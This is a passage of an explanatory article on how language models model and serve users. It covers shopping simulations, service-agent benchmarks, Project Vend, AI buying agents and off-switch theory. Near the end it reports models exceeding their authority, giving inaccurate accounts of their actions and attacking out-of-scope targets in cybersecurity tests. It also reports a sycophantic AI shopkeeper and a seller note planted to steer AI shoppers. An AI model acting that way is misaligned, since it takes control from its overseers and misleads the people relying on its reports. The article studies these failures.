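In the second method, a model judged one visit at a time, and Gupta and Kamble averaged its 80 answers for each product. The ranking improved steadily as they included more visits, as one would expect if many of the errors were independent. But when they put all 80 visits to a product into one prompt and asked for 80 answers, the correlation fell by 0.10 to 0.16. On Coveo, the answers within a prompt had become much more alike in a way that was unrelated to how often people bought the product, so their errors no longer cancelled out.

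The third method worked best in most cases and needed only 125 prompts, compared with 80,000 for the second. Gupta and Kamble think comparisons show the model what is normal for the shop. An average viewing time of 40 seconds could mean strong interest at one shop and boredom at another. Averaging can't supply this context, because a model that misjudges what is normal will repeat the mistake in every prompt.

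Conventional methods did better where past sales were available. The best model's side-by-side ranking reached 66–89% of the correlation of a random forest, a standard method that Gupta and Kamble trained on thousands of products with known sales. The forest had to train on 200 to 400 products to match the language model at predicting Coveo purchases, but on only 15 to 25 to match it at predicting what people put in the basket. A rule that ranked products only by the average price of their most-viewed competitor also beat every language model at predicting what people put in the basket. A language model is therefore most useful to a shop with few past sales to learn from. But Gupta and Kamble tested only the order of the products, so a shop couldn't use these predictions to decide how many of each to stock. Some of the Coveo records include browsing after the purchase, which may have made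 the task easier.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) studied models that look at pictures of shelves. Two of the three researchers work for Intellicia, the Korean seller of simulated consumers. They built simulated shoppers from the records of American households and had three 2026 models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, shop for them in a virtual store. On average, a category in a household's simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of that household's later real trips. For categories from one of the household's old trips, the figure was 28.8%, so the models added almost nothing to what the records already showed.

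The models did better at predicting differences between groups. Given only a short description of each household and the average habits of its age group, they predicted group differences that correlated with the real ones at 0.30 and 0.25 in two samples. A regression trained on 383 other households reached 0.13. In Taiwan, customers who lived far from the store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby. The simulated customers bought 1.30 times as many, although none of the American data included distance. General knowledge about people seems to help models predict group differences, even if it doesn't let them distinguish one household from another.

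At the shelf itself, Kim and colleagues found errors that no amount of averaging would remove. They showed the models shelves of 12 products labelled A to L and asked them to choose one. To separate the reasons for a choice, they moved every product through every position, changed the order of the letters, and fitted an extended logit rule:

P(choose product j) ∝ exp(letter effect + position effect + product effect)

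Labelling a product with the letter A multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by between 2.3 and 8.8, depending on the model. GPT-6 Luna had the strongest preference, and would choose A about 44% of the time instead of 8% if the products were equally attractive and the other letters had no effect. The models also favoured the top shelf far more than people do. When Kim and colleagues turned the picture upside down, Claude and Qwen favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image.

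If a thousand simulated shoppers all saw a new laptop at the top left, labelled A, the models' bias toward that position and letter would make it look like a success. The bias is much weaker when the shopper has a clear need. In those cases, the models picked the one suitable product 90–96% of the time, whatever its label. In other cases, a company can shuffle the labels and positions between shoppers so that the effects average out, or estimate the effects once and subtract them. On photographs of real shelves, subtraction reduced how often Qwen chose the product with the first letter from 37.3% to 10.0%, close to the 9.0% that an even choice would give.

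After this correction, the rankings agreed better with the model's own preferences, as measured on other pictures of the same products. Kim and colleagues did not compare the rankings with what real shoppers would choose from the same shelves. If a model ranks a laptop higher than customers would, it will do so whatever letter the laptop is given and whichever shelf it appears on, so a company can discover the mismatch only from what customers buy.

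## Language models that serve customers or buy for them

A model that deals with real customers can fail them for reasons unrelated to how well it understands them. Suppose the father's new laptop arrives with a cracked screen a week before term starts. The assistant may tell him that he has 14 days to return it when he has 30. It may try to order a replacement and fail because the shop's stock system is down. Or it may promptly refund him when he wanted a working laptop by Monday. Only the last failure comes from misjudging what he wants, but all three leave him unhappy, so we can't tell them apart from a satisfaction score.

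### Testing a service agent on a simulated customer

The best-known test of service agents is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 115 tasks about orders from an online shop and 50 about airline bookings. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as returning one item and exchanging another. A second model, the agent, has the company's rules and tools for looking up and changing database records. The two chat until the customer is finished.

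A program then scores the agent. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). An agent that exchanges the wrong item fails, even if the conversation was pleasant.

Yao and colleagues also measured reliability with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate attempts. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of solving it eight times in a row. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks.

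A successor, τ²-bench (2025), adds telephone support, where the customer also has to act, such as by changing a phone setting. The agent has to keep track of what the customer can see and has already tried. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of these tasks, so it probably rarely misread the customer, although the customer was played by a language model too.

### How simulated customers differ from people

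Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people, who played the same customers in all 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, with the same rules, tools and database, so wrong facts and broken tools can't easily explain a difference between its results with people and with simulated customers.

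GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues also tried 31 models as simulated customers. GPT-5.2 did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

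The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. In an example from the paper, a simulated customer opens with her name, email address, order number and order date, whereas a real customer would give only her first name and say she needs help with a return. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
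| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues counted these with word lists and simple text patterns, so the percentages are approximate. They then scored how well each simulated share M matched the human share H:

match = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The overall score combines many such scores with measures of how well a simulator reproduces the agent's success rates and people's ratings. People compared with other people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025, scored 76.0. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, slightly more than GPT-5.1, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate customers more realistically.

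Zhou and colleagues also gave a simulator, GPT-5-mini, instructions describing how people behave. On 50 tasks, the instructions made some of its behavior more like people's but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Similarly, an instruction Chen gave the simulated parents in the previous section made them more reluctant whether or not the real parents went on to pay.

The participants in this study were only playing customers, which may have lowered the 63.6%. Someone who overlooks the second item on an instruction sheet causes a failure, while a customer who really wanted to return that item might not have overlooked it. But real customers also have more reason to lose patience than people paid to play them.

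The participants' judgments hardly agreed with the automatic check. They rated 71% of the conversations that failed it as successful, compared with about 67% of those that passed. Part of the problem is the check, which can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal and which later audits found to contain errors. The participants may also have been wrong, since a customer in a chat window can't see whether the agent changed the right record. A company that used a model to rate the conversations instead would get inflated ratings, since GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

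Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, which they chose by how often it had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so its average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants, its average was 45.2%.

The differences are larger within groups of tasks than on average. On tasks that GPT-4o had solved in three of five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants. On tasks it had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8%. Luck probably explains some of the improvement on the tasks it had always failed. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so GPT-4o may have been able to solve a few of these tasks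 occasionally. Luck doesn't explain the drop on the other tasks. GPT-4o solved about 68% of all the retail tasks with simulated customers, so tasks picked because they had scored 60% should, if anything, have gone slightly better the next time. Still, the 39.0% and 30.8% figures are each based on only three tasks.

GPT-4o's success rate also varied with the participants' dialect. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group. The overall difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young participants from the United States, India,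 Kenya and Nigeria were small enough to be due to chance. A shop that tests its agent on one simulated customer would not discover that the agent was failing some groups of real customers more often than others.

Changing the simulated customer can also change the agent's score. GPT-4o solved 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing two agents should therefore at least test both with the same simulated customer.

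Simulated customers are not very critical of shopping assistants. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models playing customers tried Amazon's assistant Rufus and decided to put something in the basket in 76 of 80 sessions. The high number is not surprising, because they were told to shop, but they also picked different products than the people in the study did and gave more uniformly positive feedback. A company that relies on such tests could easily overestimate how good its assistant is.

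### Anthropic's shopkeeper

Real customers can also find and exploit a model's weaknesses. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's own account, *Project Vend* (2025), the model chose what to stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online, and talked to customers through Anthropic's chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The shop was supposed to make a profit but lost money.

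Employees soon learned that they could talk Claudius into discounts. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. It also offered employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed within days.

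This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind. Claudius could state who its customers were and see why a discount for nearly all of them made no sense, but its behavior didn't change for long. It also misjudged what people would pay. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

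Other errors had nothing to do with understanding customers. For a while, Claudius told people to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it had quoted a price without finding out what they cost.

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave discounts too easily because it was trained to be helpful. If so, it may have understood that customers were only asking to see whether it would say yes, and agreed anyway, which would make this a problem of sycophancy rather than misunderstanding.

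In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it moved the shop to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5), gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and orders, required it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added another model as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by about half, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the compulsory procedures, but it changed too many things at once to show how much each contributed. A rule that every price must cover the shop's costs works even when the model misjudges the customer or is too accommodating.

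### When the model does the buying

An agent that buys on someone's behalf has to work out what that person wants and when they would want to be consulted. It often starts with very little information. Fortune (2025) notes that retailers have long guarded their customers' purchase histories from rivals, so an agent from another company usually can't use them. On the video platform Kuaishou, a user's behaviour could be predicted only with that user's own history.

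Market Business News reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University on how hard agents look for information. Their working paper, revised in October 2026, has not been peer reviewed. They had eight models choose between packages of coffee in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. A model had to request each piece of information separately, so the researchers could see what it had looked at before choosing.

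The weight matters because a small bag can have a lower price but cost more per kilogram. If a 250-gram bag costs $6 and a one-kilogram bag costs $15, the small bag costs $24 per kilogram. An agent that never checks the weight will probably buy the small bag.

Wadi and Ma gave the models either a vague goal or the specific goal of finding the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight. Looking up information was either free or cost a simulated $10 each time. The table shows how often the models chose that coffee.

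| Goal | Free to look | $10 per look |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When looking was free, the models nearly always treated unit price as something a customer would care about, even though the vague goal didn't state this. When looking cost money, they often skipped the weight. This may not be a mistake, since few customers would want an agent to spend $10 of their money to learn the weight of a $6 bag of coffee. But the cost lowered the result by 60 percentage points under the vague goal and by only 11 under the specific one, so the models evidently did much less to satisfy a preference they had inferred than one the customer had stated.

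The $10 charge was artificial, and so was making the models request the dollars and cents of a price separately. Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and models could still leave out the weight. Commercial agents don't pay to read a product page, but each page uses computing time that the company running them pays for, while the customer bears the loss from a poor purchase. The experiment doesn't show whether commercial agents skip product details for this reason.

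### Buying in spite of doubts

In November 2026, Manic, who writes for the website No Hacks, had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shop for Christmas presents. Search Engine Journal published his account. For each product, such as a scented candle or an air fryer, the model could search ten invented listings, ask the customer a question, or buy. In about half of the 6,156 shopping trips, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the other listings' prices. The fake candle cost $6, and the others cost $24 to $40.

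The models bought the fake on 37% of the trips where it was available. Among the top models, Anthropic's Claude Opus never bought it in 360 trips, Google's Gemini 4 Argon bought it on 16% of its trips, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 22%. The three companies' cheaper models did worse, ranging from 39% for GPT-6 Luna to 60% for Claude Haiku.

In 315 cases, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but in 137 of them (43%) it bought the fake anyway. Models were therefore no more careful than usual when they wrote down a doubt, although not all the models show their reasoning, and those that do may differ from the rest. Across the 315 cases, the models asked the customer ten questions, all about the size of the slippers.

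Asking about slippers is reasonable, because the agent can't buy them without a size, but it can buy the candle without asking anything. The models seem to have asked only when they lacked a detail they needed for the purchase, and not when they had found out something the customer would want to know. Previous sections described models that seldom ask what a customer wants, and the models here also failed to tell the customer what they suspected.

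The models bought the fake 53% of the time when the customer asked for the best value, compared with 19% when he stated no preference. A high rating at a low price looks like good value if one believes the listing, but a customer who asks for good value presumably also wants to receive the candle. To recognise the fake, a model has to consider that the seller may have invented the reviews to deceive buyers.

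Manic published the requests and answers, but nobody has tested people on the same listings, so it isn't clear how many shoppers would also have bought the $6 candle. He tested the models directly rather than through the companies' shopping apps, which may make additional checks.

The same test also included a seller's note, hidden from people, that told AI agents to choose a certain listing. The models chose that listing only 14 times in 6,156 trips, although they often accepted the seller's numbers.

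### Whose taste the agent follows

In Manic's trips without the fake, the models chose a listing with 4.9 stars 78% of the time and one with a genuinely lower price 16% of the time. Many customers might agree with that choice, but the models had only the customers' requests and budgets. They relied on their own preferences, as did the models that booked hotel rooms in an earlier section.

These preferences differ between models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online store that showed eight listings per category, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. They tended to avoid listings marked as sponsored and to choose those the store endorsed. They also preferred lower prices and better ratings, but how strongly varied greatly between models.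 A customer who switches to a different agent may therefore get a different product even if what he wants hasn't changed.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares agents with people. Its agents browsed a simulated store and could click, scroll and go back until they put something in the basket or had taken ten actions. Ratings, prices, product order and small nudges changed the agents' choices far more than people's. People's habits and tastes limit how much a label can sway them, while an agent without information about its customer has nothing similar to limit the label's influence.

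Some of this may depend on how a company sets up its agent. In Manic's test, the models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first on the list and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions with five models to data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was weaker, and they were least likely to inspect those in the middle. Position affected which product the models chose mainly when they did little reasoning. A company that turns reasoning down to save money may therefore make its agent more likely to buy products at the top of the page.

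Information about the customer should reduce these effects. Kim and colleagues found that when the simulated shopper had a clear need, models picked the one suitable product over 90% of the time, whatever its label. *EComAgentBench* (2026) makes agents gather this information themselves. It splits a shopper's requirements among the first request, a saved profile and the answers to follow-up questions, so an agent has to consult all three to learn every requirement. The agent has up to 100 steps to recommend a single product.

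### When to confirm and when to hand over

An agent doesn't need to understand its customer as accurately when mistakes do little harm. Asking the customer to confirm a purchase, or asking any other question, is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the burden on them.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure it has chosen what the customer wants, and the customer would pay $1 to avoid being asked. If the item is a phone case with free returns, and he would pay about $5 to avoid the trouble of returning it, the expected loss from buying without asking is 0.05 × $5 = $0.25. That is less than $1, so the agent can buy it. For a $900 hotel room that can't be cancelled, the expected loss is up to $45, so the agent should ask.

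The agent is equally sure in both cases, and only the possible loss differs. That loss is usually easier to estimate than the chance of a mistake, because the price and the return policy are on the page. A company can therefore set sensible limits without trusting the model's confidence in its reading of the customer. The company should look at returns and complaints, rather than sales, to find out how often the agent is right. Mastercard reports that the share of shoppers who buy is 15–20% higher with its AI assistant than with traditional search, according to *What we lose when artificial intelligence does our shopping* (Bartholomew and Becher, 2026). Like o3's success at persuasion, this is weak evidence that the assistant understands shoppers.

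A customer's tastes also don't determine what he has allowed an agent to do. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests this distinction. The agent gets a card with the customer's history and current request, a product, how well the product fits his general taste, its price compared with his limit, and the return policy. It then decides how far to go: recommend the product, put it on a shortlist, put it in the basket, go to the checkout or buy it. It can also ask for clarification or stop. In one version, the instructions tell it that the customer wants the purchase completed and doesn't want to hear from it unless truly necessary. This makes a question more of a bother to the customer, but he would still lose just as much money if the agent mistakenly bought something non-refundable.

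Manic's results show why a company shouldn't leave this decision entirely to the model. A program that halted the purchase whenever the model wrote that a deal looked suspicious would have stopped 137 of the 1,202 fake purchases, or 11%. A fixed rule to check with the customer whenever a price is less than half what the other sellers charge would have stopped all of them. The rule would also interrupt the customer for some genuine clearance sales, but that is a minor inconvenience.

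Most customers seem to want to approve purchases themselves for now. Bartholomew and Becher cite a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company in which most consumers said they wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. In a survey for Visa, reported in CTV News' *Canadians are turning to AI for holiday shopping but plenty aren’t sold*, only 4% of Canadian respondents planned to buy gifts through AI assistants or shopping agents. Press accounts disagree about whether Meta's agent Muse needs the customer's approval to buy. The CTV article says the shopper must approve each purchase, whereas Otago Daily Times' *New AI shopping agents promise better bargains. But who pays the price?* describes an agent that can buy without approval.

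A request for approval helps only if it shows what the customer would object to. A father who sees "Laptop, $650. Confirm?" can't tell that the laptop weighs three kilograms. The agent should state what it assumed about him ("I took it that she'll use it at a desk") and any doubts it has about the offer. It should probably not boast about how well it knows him. Bartholomew and Becher describe a travel study in which people who heard that their choices were predictable deliberately picked options that didn't fit their stated preferences.

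A customer service assistant needs only a rough idea of the customer for tasks such as checking where an order is or cancelling one that hasn't shipped. The customer says what he wants, nearly everyone who asks wants the same thing, and the shop can usually correct a mistake. When customers in the same situation may want different things, offering a choice is often easier than guessing. For example, the assistant can ask the father with the cracked screen whether he would like a refund or a replacement by Monday.

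The agent should hand over to a person when it can no longer tell what would satisfy the customer, for example when he keeps rejecting its proposals or the rules don't cover his situation. Companies will have trouble testing this with simulated customers, which rarely get angry and tend to politely try something else when the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents on many tasks with simulated customers, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. Given what Seshadri and colleagues found, those people should differ in age and in how they speak.

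### Who pays for a mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The chatbot had given a wrong fact, which anyone could check against the airline's published rules. When an agent misjudges what a customer wants, there may be no such record to check its choice against. For example, an agent might buy a heavy laptop for a girl who walks to school, because her father never mentioned weight. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the father will probably bear the cost unless he can return the laptop.

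A record of what an agent saw helps when the customer's instruction was precise. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay would fit the budget, however well it understood the customer. If it had booked and the bill had been too high, the agent would have had the only record of what the page had shown. The page did state the cancellation rule exactly, which gave the agent a reason to decline without knowing the total.

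Some payment systems now record what the customer authorised. If the customer asked for "three nights, at most $900 including tax", people can later check whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the seller charged more than it had advertised. A request for "a good laptop for my daughter" is too vague for this check.

Customers may also lose money by using a worse agent without noticing. The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers describes a test marketplace where Anthropic had Claude models trade for people. In some rounds, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which one they had. Sellers with Opus received $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median item cost $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. It is unclear from these figures whether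 Opus better understood what the other side would accept or simply bargained harder.

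## What the modelling of users means for alignment

Suppose an assistant sells the father a three-kilogram laptop, and his daughter has to carry it to school every day. The assistant may not have known that she would. It may have known and picked the laptop with the best reviews anyway. Or it may have known, and also noticed that the father hates to admit when he doesn't understand technical talk, so it used plenty of it to sell him the model with the highest profit margin.

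All three cases are failures of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves intend and value. They look the same from outside, since the daughter ends up with a heavy laptop each time, but they need different remedies. Asking the father more questions would help an assistant that lacks information about what he wants. It would do little for one that has this information but doesn't act on it, and it would give a manipulative one more information to manipulate him with.

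One way to tell whether a model fails because it lacks information about the user is to supply that information and see whether its behaviour changes. When Wu and colleagues did this, models did far better at later tasks, so missing information explained most of the failures on those tasks. But the tasks didn't reward models for ignoring or exploiting the user, so they are a poor test of whether models do either.

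### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on their actions and on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates as it watches the human act. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

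Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, they make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she barely prefers paperclips. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. A robot that started with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely would then estimate θ at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot can infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

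Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

In the father's case, the assistant has found a laptop and thinks there is a 70% chance that it suits him. Buying it is worth 6 to him if it does and −4 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Ordering without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3. If the assistant shows him the order first and he always judges correctly, he cancels the bad purchases and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The difference of 1.2 is the expected loss he prevents.

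In general, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, and E stands for the average over what the robot believes. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Nobody has to program the robot to accept an off switch, because being switched off by someone who knows better serves its own goal. It does have to treat the person's decision as evidence about U. If it regards being switched off as bad luck, like a lightning strike, it gains nothing by waiting.

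People also make mistakes. If the father wrongly approves or wrongly cancels with probability e, asking him is worth 4.2 − 5.4e, which is better than ordering at once only if e is below about 22%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a formula for robots whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

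Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the value of the action, and P(override) is the probability that the person goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the value that would be lost through overrides if they were independent of U.

A wrong model of the person can undo all this. If the father errs 10% of the time but the assistant estimates 30%, it will order without asking, even though asking would have been worth 0.66 more. Overconfidence about his tastes has the same effect. An assistant that expects people to choose more consistently than they do, like the one that became sure of a shopper after three choices, will underestimate the value of asking and so not ask.

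More evidence doesn't necessarily fix this. As the robot's uncertainty falls to zero, its incentive to wait does too. That is harmless if the robot has learned what the person wants, but a robot that misreads behaviour can become just as certain of something false. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't rule out such misreadings.

Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Similarly, an assistant might read the father's email instead of asking him.

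Later work has refined these results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do given any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the original paper's assumptions as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough, as the example of the father who errs too often shows.

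Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and small grid worlds with goals such as collecting gemstones. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning as still too slow to do while the robot is helping someone, and exactly solves only problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods that achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward in the long run. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is wrong.

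Preference training doesn't require a language model to track its uncertainty about the user, and it may well reward a confident guess.

### Knowing and caring

Models sometimes fail to act on what they know because of a lapse. Llama-3.1-8B predicted a character's behaviour much better after a reminder of what the character believed. Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, agreed that its staff discount made no sense and then went on offering it. Reminders and fixed procedures help with such lapses. An older and more serious worry is that a system might understand people perfectly while pursuing goals other than theirs.

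Rob Bensinger, who was associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization, raised this worry in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argues that programmers have to give a system its goal at the start, when neither they nor the system fully understands what they value. By the time the system is capable enough to know what they meant, it is already pursuing the goal they wrote. It may know that they would have wanted something else, but nothing makes it act on that knowledge.

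In 2023, many people thought language models had weakened the case for pessimism, because GPT-4 mostly did what its users meant. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) gave a careful version of this view. Barnett grants that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligent machine to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument is about a step in between that he calls value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.

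Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers had also treated this step as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about a machine that could grant a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out. GPT-4 would recognize what is wrong with both outcomes and explain it if asked. Barnett concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI suggested, so its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

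Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. His central distinction is between a system's picture of the world, which gets better as the system gets smarter, and its preferences, which don't. The complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the preferences, and nobody knows how to put it there reliably.

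Others in the discussion tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. In one summary, Barnett's side answers that the message can now be very short, since a program could ask GPT what is good. A critic objected that a program could just as easily phone a stranger, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Defenders replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

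Vojta Kovarik thinks current models do care about our preferences, but questions whether more powerful ones will do so robustly, including when they search much harder for ways to score well. This seems the most useful framing because it suggests something to test. Suppose a model judges laptops well but badly overrates one in a thousand. Someone who shows it three laptops has about a 0.3% chance of including one it overrates. An agent that searches 10,000 listings for the highest rating will almost certainly find an overrated laptop, and will probably buy it. A value function can therefore be as good as an ordinary person in conversation and still be unsafe for a strong optimiser to maximise.

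Barnett's case is strongest for values that nearly everyone shares, such as keeping one's mother alive, and weaker for what a particular person wants. GPT-5.4 usually identified which of two lives most people would prefer, but descriptions of individuals hardly improved its predictions about them. Part of the dispute is about what "human values" means. Barnett means the judgements ordinary people would give, while some of his critics mean what people would want if they knew far more and had reflected far longer, which nobody can check by asking them today.

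### GPT-6.1 Astra

It is hard to tell whether a model cares about what its users want. One participant in the discussion asked what evidence could show that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted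 scope.

Misunderstanding could explain some of this. A user who asks an agent to do a task often does want it to use whatever tools it needs, and an agent could sincerely overestimate how much the user would allow. It could also have known that it lacked permission and carried on because training had rewarded finished tasks, or it may never have considered whether it had permission.

The model's inaccurate accounts of its actions are more suggestive. If it mainly left out actions the user would object to, it must have had some idea which ones those were. If it was wrong about harmless actions just as often, it may simply be bad at keeping track of what it does. The press reports don't make clear which of these happened or what instructions the model had, and OpenAI still has to investigate the cause.

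The evidence about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is better. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested that model in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks through other organisations' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked simulated targets after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because the action was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

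That is hard to explain as ignorance of the rule. The same pattern appeared on a small scale when the models wrote that a Christmas deal looked suspicious and then bought it. But the Institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that the targets weren't real, in which case it would have been sincere in giving "harmless" as a reason. A model's written reasoning also may not show what caused its action.

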